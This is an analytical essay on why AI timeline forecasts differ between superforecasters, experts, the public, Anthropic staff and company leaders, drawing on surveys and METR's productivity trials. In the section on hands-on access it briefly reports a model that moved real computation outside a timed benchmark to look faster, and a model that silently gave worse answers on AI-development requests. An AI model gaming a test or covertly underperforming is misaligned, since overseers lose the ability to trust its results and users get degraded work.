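If an AI career made people expect faster progress, people without one would probably expect slower progress. LEAP's superforecasters did at first. In the 2025 waves, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, slower in 26% and faster in 4%. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

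By spring 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. Their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

Three years is a small difference for AGI, since the experts' own 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the experts' careers make their dates much too early. Superforecasters also raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than experts did. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large that impact would be by 2040, on a scale where each level is a bigger class of technology. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose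 by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A change in membership can't explain the rise, because both averages cover the same people. New evidence about AI is the natural explanation, especially for the superforecasters, who have little to gain from promoting AI.

Experts and the public differ more. The public forecast less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's comparisons and more progress in 21%. One exception was the question about three scenarios for 2030, where the average member of the public expected 26% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and the average expert expected 23%.

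In 2025, Pew Research Center found a very large gap between around 1,000 AI experts and 5,000 other US adults, but on a different question. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* reports that 56% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

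Pew asked whether AI will do good, not how fast it will improve. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and mass unemployment in 2029 would predict a negative effect. Careers may explain some of the gap, since people who work on AI have reasons to think well of it. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about AI's overall impact on the country over 20 years, about 70% of superforecasters expected a positive impact, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

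The public's 42% in LEAP is also far above the 17% in Pew's survey. This may be partly because LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who took an active part in earlier research, though wording and timing may matter too. The 25-point difference between the two public samples is larger than the gap between LEAP's experts and its public.

Men and women in Pew's expert group were divided by an equally large margin. 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. A difference in views between two employers' staff may therefore have little to do with the employers if one has a larger share of men.

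### Researchers at frontier companies

Surveys of "industry" include so few people from frontier companies that the interviews by Field and colleagues are useful despite the small sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. One topic was the path to AI that can contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models.

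Most of the researchers at frontier companies thought the path was fairly clear and would require only gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. The former company researchers had mixed views. Participants also tended to say their colleagues agreed with them.

The division between company staff and other experts wasn't complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Much of the disagreement is about how hard that would be, a technical question on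 which people could differ without any financial motive.

With seven people in one group and nine in the other, the gap between them could well be due to chance. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If employers made no difference to people's views, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about one time in eight. The sample also wasn't random, because ten participants came through recommendations and professional contacts. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the transcripts into categories for the group comparisons, and it may have misclassified some of them.

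Field and colleagues gave everyone the same definitions, so wording probably explains little of the difference. Incentive, knowledge and selection effects all remain possible. Comparing former staff with current staff might have helped to separate these effects. Both groups once made the same career choice, so that choice would not explain a difference between their views. But there were only four former staff, and people who lose faith in the technology may also be more likely to leave.

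Anthropic's August 2026 surveys of its own staff and of US adults have much larger samples. The table combines results from NDTV, TecnoAndroid and IT之家. The public figures for work and unemployment are from US workers, and Anthropic's researchers inferred the growth figures from other answers.

| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have made a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
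| Average share of their own work that AI could do | 75% | 28% |
| Share of people who think AI could do at least 80% of their work | More than half | 5% |
| Unemployment rate | Most say above 12% | Most say about 8% or lower |
| Median implied economic growth | 17.1% a year | 5.4% a year |

Sampling error on the 52-point gap in the first row is only about two points, but the public's answer isn't very stable. When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points in about a month.

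The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, despite differing so much about 2030. TecnoAndroid argues that access to better models can't fully explain the gap, because staff with better access should also rate present AI more highly. This is a reasonable point, but greater knowledge could still explain much of the gap. Staff who have watched several generations of models develop from the inside could agree with outsiders about what AI can do now and still know more about how fast it is improving.

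Comparing Anthropic's staff with technical workers who use AI regularly, rather than with all US workers, narrows the gap by about a quarter, from 47 points to 35. US workers as a whole thought AI could do 28% of their work by 2030. Those in computing, engineering and science said 33%, and the regular AI users among them said 40%. The remaining 35 points could come from better tools, work that is easier to automate, who chooses to join Anthropic, or what staff have at stake once they are there.

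Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so its staff may already be seeing what others will see later. This head start probably explains only part of the difference in forecasts. If it explained all of it, the staff would expect AI's share of their work to reach 28%, US workers' forecast for 2030, a year and a half before then. They would then have to expect a jump to 75% in 18 months, which seems unlikely given how heavily they already use AI.

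In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Much of the groups' disagreement about the economy may therefore come from their disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

The survey's main weakness for comparing experts is that it included no outside experts. University AI researchers might have answered more like the staff (91%) or more like the public (39%). The best available substitute is a rough comparison with LEAP, whose median expert in 2025 expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, below the 6.8% that past trends would suggest. Such growth would be unlikely alongside unemployment above 12%, so Anthropic's staff probably expect far more disruption than LEAP's experts did. But the questions were different, and the staff answered after another year of rapid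 progress.

### What the companies' leaders forecast

Company leaders' forecasts are much easier to find than their employees'. The table compares some of them with the survey medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collected most of the leaders' forecasts from before September 2025, and Digg reported Legg's forecast of November 2026.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
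| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | "Increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | A system he considers AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035, possibly the early end |
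| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% chance by 2042 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | Median of 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | Median of 2047 |

Most of these milestones don't match. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do, so a system could meet his definition years before it met the Institute's.

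The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of their 80% chance before 2100), compared with Legg's 65% before 2028. Both could be right if AI takes more than ten years to go from matching typical professionals to matching top ones, though such a long delay would surprise people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

Amodei's milestone is closer to LEAP's, so the difference in definitions explains less of the gap in his case, though it still explains some. "Almost all things" allows for exceptions, whereas a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay LEAP's version of AGI for years. Amodei's statement also has no cost limit and doesn't depend on a panel's agreement.

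The survey dates show how misleading such comparisons can be. HLMI is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical work and must be cheaper than human labour. Yet ESPAI's researchers put HLMI at 2042, while LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050. Differences in the respondents, the questions and how organisers combined the answers must have outweighed the difference in difficulty. An eight-year gap between two sources may therefore mean very little. The gap between the leaders and the surveys is often 15 to 20 years or more, so it is much more likely to reflect a real disagreement.

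Timing explains a little of the gap between these forecasts. LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, and Hassabis and Legg made their latest forecasts that autumn. Some of LEAP's experts may have changed their predicted dates since they answered.

Doubting that current methods can produce AGI does not necessarily contradict the leaders' forecasts, though writers often quote another survey of such doubts against them. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported that about three quarters of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, only 27% of respondents in Field's survey agreed that existing methods could do it. Neither question was about timing, and a researcher could think AGI needs one more big idea and expect someone to have it next year. The respondents would contradict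 the leaders' forecasts only if they believed the missing ideas were many years away.

The written explanations from LEAP's experts help explain why they disagree with the leaders. One wrote that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. Another expected bottlenecks, because when AI speeds up some parts of the economy, the work it can't yet do holds back the rest. Some mentioned earlier predictions by company leaders that they thought had failed, such as Musk's about driverless cars. The first two arguments are mostly about how fast the economy will change, so an expert could accept them and still agree with Amodei about what AI will be able to do.

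Company staff may also expect slower progress than their own leaders do. Taken literally, Amodei's January 2025 forecast presumably implies that AI will be capable of nearly all of Anthropic employees' work by 2030. The employees' average forecast was 75% of their work, and almost half gave a figure below 80%. Their forecasts about jobs were closer to his. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and most of the staff expect unemployment above 12% in 2030. Their median forecast is that AI will be able to do 95% of the work of creating a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家.

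The leaders have also disagreed with each other. In 2025 Hassabis's forecast range began about three years after Amodei's ended, although both ran companies that stood to gain from excitement about AGI. Their incentives may have differed in strength, since Google's other businesses can pay for DeepMind's research while Anthropic depended on outside investors. Or they may have judged the technology differently.

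Any of these explanations could apply to company leaders, who also choose which milestones to predict. The leaders look more extreme partly because of how their quotations were chosen. LEAP's researchers picked well-known claims to contrast with their panel's forecasts, and news outlets are unlikely to report an executive's prediction that AGI will arrive as late as 2050.

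## Reputation, community and politics

Social and political stakes can bias forecasts, just as money can. An academic's colleagues may think less of her for naming an unfashionable date, and her next grant may depend on her topic seeming urgent. These stakes can push forecasts earlier or later, and sceptics have them as much as believers do.

### Fitting in with colleagues

Suppose people shade their public forecasts towards what they think their colleagues believe:

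stated date = (1 − w) × own date + w × colleagues' supposed date

where w is the weight a person gives to fitting in. With w = 0.3, a company engineer who privately expects AGI in 2050 but thinks her colleagues expect it in 2035 would say 2045 or 2046. A professor who also expects it in 2050 but thinks his department expects it in 2080 would say 2059. They would seem to disagree by more than 13 years while privately agreeing.

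This can happen even if both are wrong about their colleagues, and researchers sometimes are. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents gave their views on contested issues and guessed their colleagues' views. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that making models bigger would solve most of the field's problems. That belief is a common reason for expecting AGI soon, so researchers who doubted it may have wrongly thought they were in the minority.

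The study warns that respondents' answers probably lie somewhere between real beliefs and signalling. It argues that comparing these answers with respondents' guesses about others' answers still works, because signalling affects the guesses too. This is only partly convincing, since respondents could signal in their own answers and still guess honestly about everyone else's.

ESPAI respondents also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot". But Adamczewski's analysis of the same survey found that respondents' forecasts varied very widely.

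Specialists can do better than this. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts who study whether computers could have experiences of their own. They forecast when that might happen, and predicted their group's median answer. Those from philosophy, science and social science guessed 33.2% on average, and the actual median was 35%. Part of their pay depended on the accuracy of such guesses, so they had a reason to be careful.

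### Looking foolish

Researchers have been embarrassed before by predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions about human-level AI, includes six from before 1980. All six put it less than 30 years away, so all those dates had passed by 2010.

Anyone who remembers this has a reason to give a late date or no date at all. A late date is also safer because forecasters who say 2080, unlike those who say 2030, will probably have retired before that year arrives.

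Fast progress also embarrasses sceptics. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad five years before AI experts had expected. After a few such surprises, researchers may worry more about seeming out of touch than about seeming gullible, and the same fear of ridicule would then lead them to give earlier dates. This might help explain why ESPAI's date for HLMI moved so much more than its task forecasts between 2022 and 2023, though there is no direct evidence for it.

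Careers can also make it hard to change one's mind. It would be awkward for the head of a charity that warns about superintelligence to tell donors that AGI is 60 years away, or for a writer known for debunking AI hype to tell readers that it is three years away. Some people do revise their forecasts away from the views they are known for, as Kokotajlo did when he moved his dates later after *AI 2027*.

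Another suspected motive is the hope of living to see AGI. According to the Maes-Garreau law, forecasters predict that a great technology will arrive just before they die. If so, older forecasters should expect a shorter wait. AI Impacts found practically no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (−0.017), which is good evidence against a strong effect.

### Dates as arguments about regulation

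Early and late dates can each support a case for stricter rules or against them.

| | For stricter rules | Against stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Governments have little time to prepare | Slowing down would let a rival country get there first |
| AGI is far off | Rules should tackle the harm AI does already | Rules for imaginary systems would hold back useful ones |

We can therefore infer little about a forecaster's politics from the date she predicts. O’Donovan, Gurakan and their team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment (making AI do what people want) as their main worry: 5% did, compared with 1%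 of the others.

AI researchers as a whole disagree about how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% a faster one. Many in both groups could have a political reason to prefer one forecast date to another.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told *Scientific American* that vague talk of extinction is a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Someone who believes this has a reason to play down forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon, and someone who thinks governments are unprepared has a reason to stress them.

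### How people sort themselves into fields

Even if nobody distorted their forecasts, forecasts would still differ between fields, because people choose a field partly based on what they already believe. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's timeline as reflecting both knowledge about AI and other things, such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to study it. Among people who study AI, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI.

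In this invented example, 1,000 students hold one of three views about when human-level AI will arrive. Of those who expect it in 2040, 30% go into AI, compared with 15% of the middle group and 5% of those who expect it in 2090. Among those who go into AI, a fifth of the first group, a twentieth of the second and none of the third then choose AGI research.

| Expected date | All students | AGI research | Other AI research | Stay out of AI |
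|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 300 | 18 | 72 | 210 |
| 2060 | 400 | 3 | 57 | 340 |
| 2090 | 300 | 0 | 15 | 285 |
| Average date | 2063 | 2043 | 2053 | 2065 |

AGI researchers end up expecting human-level AI ten years earlier than other AI researchers do and 22 years earlier than outsiders do, even though nobody has learned anything, changed their mind or earned any money. The AGI researchers' average is 20 years earlier than the average for all the students. The outsiders' average is only two years later than the average for all the students, because so few people left the group.

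People's choice of whether to enter the field can bias overall forecasts if groups aren't counted in proportion to their size. Journalists and survey organisers mostly ask the people who chose the field. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, applies this criticism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of writers who said a singularity was near and relied on expert surveys instead. The study argues that many of the experts had probably absorbed those writers' ideas, so the surveys hid the influence and made it look scientific. That may be true of the AGI conference-goers in Müller and Bostrom's own survey. It is less convincing for the most cited AI authors, who were much less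 likely to share the AGI group's outlook but forecast a date only ten years later than that group did.

Sceptics also self-select, since people who think AGI is distant but worry about discrimination or surveillance are more likely to go into AI ethics than AI safety. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to *Scientific American* that ESPAI leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Adding them would broaden the sample, but a survey of those conferences alone would have its own selection effect, probably towards late forecasts.

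### Public predictions since 2000

The best-known attempt to measure these differences uses AI Impacts' collection of predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about AI, commissioned the original version. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries and added some predictions, for a total of 65. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000.

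| Group | Predictions | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

People sorting themselves by optimism would explain the 18-year gap between the two kinds of AI researcher. Between people who rank equally for optimism within their own groups, the gap is about five years for the most optimistic and at least 60 years for the least.

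AI Impacts warns that these figures depend on a rough judgement of what each person worked on, and that the results for the two groups of six people are very noisy. The predictions were made over a period of at least 12 years, and AI Impacts hadn't checked whether AGI researchers made theirs earlier, which could explain some of the gap.

The dates are also rough. AI Impacts recorded the first year in which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Someone who was asked only about 2060, and agreed that human-level AI was likely by then, was recorded as 2060 even if she expected it in 2030.

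The figure for "others" is especially unreliable. In another comparison, AI Impacts uses 2062 for this group instead of 2101. A survey of similar people had a median of 2085, which is 23 years later than the 2062 figure from public statements. With 2101, the survey's date would have been 16 years earlier than the statements.

AI Impacts concluded that selection makes AGI researchers' dates too early by at most about two decades compared with other AI researchers' dates, and makes AI researchers' dates too early by at most several more decades compared with everyone else's. It reasoned that selection couldn't explain more than the whole gap because most other likely causes, such as wishful thinking, would also make the experts' dates earlier. But AI Impacts also says that expertise could make the dates earlier or later. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, as building reactors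 seems to teach people about costs, the selection effect could be larger than the gap.

It could also be much smaller, because some people may have joined the field after noticing something others had missed. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one, about two-thirds of the way to the AGI researchers' 2033. Someone who had corrected 2033 by two decades would have arrived at 2053, which most AI researchers would now probably call too late.

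### Who makes a public prediction

The people who make public predictions are a further selected group within each field. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2150 has little reason to write a book about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest will probably leave it out, so a reader who collects predictions from the ten books will find only early ones.

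Record-keeping can also skew the evidence by leaving out skeptical forecasts. In a well-known bet, Mitch Kapor said that no machine would pass the Turing test (convincing people in conversation that it is human) by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil said that one would. The original collection of forecasts counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's.

Surveys should suffer less from this, since people answer when asked, usually anonymously. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. For AI researchers, one set of interviews gave a date of 2062, while the public statements gave 2051. AI Impacts roughly estimates that publication bias makes the median date in public statements less than ten years too early. This is a reason to trust a survey of company staff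 more than a collection of quotations from them.

In an earlier analysis of 95 predictions from the same data, *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported that they could not tell experts' predictions from non-experts'. Both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. If that were right, expertise would not help in forecasting AI, and the gaps between groups would need no explanation.

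But the comparison was a mistake, as Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The published spreadsheet doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person made their prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. Their other finding, that experts disagree widely with each other, doesn't depend on that column.

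### Does thinking about the risk make people worry?

In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a higher median estimate of extinction risk (9%) than those who had thought little about them (5%). People who worry about AI may conclude that studying the danger helps researchers recognise it, while sceptics may reply that only people who are already worried study it. Grace and colleagues say either could be true.

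It takes little selection to produce a difference like this. Suppose that thinking about the subject never changes anyone's mind, and that 40% of researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance. If they are 1.5 times as likely as the others to have thought about it a lot, their share of those who have is

(1.5 × 0.4) / (1.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 50%

The median among people who have thought a lot would then be about 10%, even though nobody learned anything. Learning could produce the same numbers if a modest share of people became more worried as they read.

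Experience in AI research doesn't seem to be associated with worry in the same way. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 58% of all respondents. Technical experience alone therefore probably doesn't cause the worry. But these researchers chose AI when the field was very different, so their answers could also reflect who entered it then.

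The paper also contains a table showing a large difference that is hard to believe. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table in the paper gives both groups a median of 5% on that question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to choose at random who studied the arguments, then ask everyone again. Without such an experiment, the 9% is weak evidence that reading more would make a sceptic more worried.

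### The people who run the surveys

Survey organisers have interests too. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for AI Impacts' 2023 ESPAI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out that several of AI Impacts' funders promote effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Some researchers suspected that this had shaped the survey's questions.

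Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some told respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Van Erven took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In AI Impacts' later answer to critics, she added that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little need to please any one funder. Much of the money went toward reducing bias by paying respondents, and she argued that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on this and then bias the results on purpose.

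This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate distortion but a weaker one to Dietterich, since people who care about extinction can design an honest survey that asks a lot about it. Funders also tend to support researchers who care about the same topics, so nobody has to tell the researchers what to ask.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for similar reasons. They work in a department of science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other. Their own view is that a few powerful voices dominate the debate about AI, and they want more attention for harms that the public already worries about. They asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and emphasised that only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

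The 3% figure for existential risk depends on how one sorts the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, more than any single category in their list, though this total may count some answers twice. They did combine four kinds of misuse, which came to nearly 25%.

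The 3% doesn't contradict ESPAI's 5% median for extinction either. A researcher could think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Researchers gave similar answers when the two surveys covered similar topics. In ESPAI, 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% in the London survey chose misinformation as a possible negative effect, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The organisers' interests are more evident in the questions they chose and what they put in their summaries than in the answers.

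O'Donovan and colleagues also say their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those a step removed. But they didn't measure how close respondents were to the newest systems or how certain they felt. They found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public, who are further from the technology. This hardly supports the idea, though it doesn't refute it either, since the idea is mainly about people one step from the research.

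The survey's comparison of employers is more useful. Researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits their commercial stake. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which suggests that working for a company doesn't simply make people promote AI. "Firms" covers far more than frontier AI companies. The survey also can't show whether researchers at firms expect AGI sooner, because it included a question on whether AGI was inevitable (51% agreed) but none on when it would arrive.

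OpenAI has a much more direct interest in the results of a survey it published in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* reports that 250 researchers imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all expected AI to bring it sooner, and 72% expected it to save at least three years. The respondents had applied to an OpenAI programme for expanded access to ChatGPT and chosen to take a survey about AI, so scientists who see little use for AI were unlikely to be among them.

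Respondents could also easily answer yes, because saving a single month would count as "sooner". The 72% is more informative, but it still reflects the expectations of people who like the product enough to apply for more of it. OpenAI says on the programme's page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, that AI is accelerating research, but a survey of expectations can't establish that. OpenAI also analysed 580,186 scientific messages from 1,819 people in the programme. Only 0.4% of the average scientist's requests were for AI to carry out research on its own from start to finish, while more than half were for help with reading, learning, writing or communication.

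## What hands-on use does to estimates

In the best-known experiment on how well people judge AI's help with their own work, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Direct experience is the main reason to give company staff's forecasts extra weight, so it matters whether experience makes estimates more accurate or only moves them. In the sum for the gap between groups, the knowledge effect (K) measures how far a forecast date moves, whether or not it moves towards the truth.

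### What each kind of access reveals

Direct experience covers several activities that teach different things.

| Kind of access | What the person learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model | How quickly new versions improve, and which methods still work | How the model does in jobs the builder has never done |
| Testing a model | Where it fails on tasks that someone can grade | How it copes with vague or messy work |
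| Using it at work | Whether its output is good enough to keep | How long the same work would have taken without it |
| Seeing it before release | What the public will have in a few weeks or months | Whether a good first impression will last |

People who build AI models are best placed to see how fast AI is progressing, which matters more for a timeline than what today's models can do. But large companies divide up the work, so someone who has spent a year making training runs cheaper may know little about how useful lawyers find the finished model.

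Testers who look only at a model's scores can greatly overestimate its abilities. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a test in which the model had to make some training code run faster. Anthropic found that the model had moved the real computation outside the timed section, and threw out such runs.

Hands-on use can also lead ordinary users to underestimate a model. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. An outside researcher who tried it on her own AI research would have underestimated it unless she had found the paragraph disclosing this in a 319-page system card.

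People with early access to a model often have a connection to the seller. At the same launch, Anthropic published comments from customers who had tested the model in advance, and presumably it chose which comments to publish. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, calling the model the biggest step up since Claude Opus 4.5. Few people were better placed to judge the model, but Claude Code's creator also had an unusually strong reason to be pleased with it.

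### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, which later reported on Anthropic's pace of progress, ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

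Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then determined whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models at the time.

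| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers took 119 minutes with it but afterward believed they had taken about 80. Their estimate barely changed even after weeks of using the tools on code they knew better than almost anyone.

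The measured figure comes from a regression, because chance had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side. (The raw times differed by 34%.) Becker and colleagues fitted

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. Including F adjusts for difficulty. The change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time. Other ways of estimating the effect also gave a slowdown, and three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

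A financial stake in AI can't explain much of the experts' error. The economists mostly worked at universities and had no AI to sell, while some of the machine learning experts worked at frontier AI companies, yet the two groups' average forecasts were nearly identical. The experts also had a reason to be careful, because METR paid them for accuracy, but they still made a sincere mistake. Each could earn up to $50 (or $100, for about a third of them), with larger deductions for larger errors. Someone who forecast 38% would have earned only about $20 of the $50.

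Although the developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time overall, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

The developers may have felt faster because working with AI took less effort, as some told METR, and effort is easy to mistake for time. A later survey gives this explanation some support. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers between June and September 2026 to rate 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once without it. With AI, they reported that they searched documentation less, used debugging tools less, broke down problems less, switched tasks more and became absorbed in the work less often. Changes this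 large make it hard for programmers to compare working with AI to working without it.

In the survey, programmers with at least five years' experience perceived larger changes from AI than less experienced ones did. They may have more experience of working without AI to compare it with. Of the 14 less experienced respondents, 12 had programmed without AI for two years at most. The survey can't show whether the experienced programmers judged AI's help more accurately, because it didn't measure speed and its respondents volunteered through an email to students and posts in online communities.

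METR never claimed that AI slows down programmers in general. The developers in its trial knew their code so well that AI could add little, and their projects averaged more than a million lines. The models they used are also long out of date. A trial at Google found the opposite result on a different kind of work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same task, and those with AI finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

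### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting 10 of the original developers and 47 others. It published the results the following February (METR 2026).

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
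| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The slowdown had apparently become a speed-up, but METR warned that its data were only very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

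Leaving tasks out of an experiment can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. She doesn't want to do the four by hand, so she submits only one of them to the experiment, along with the other six. Those seven tasks would take 70 hours by hand, and AI saves 5 hours, or about 7%.

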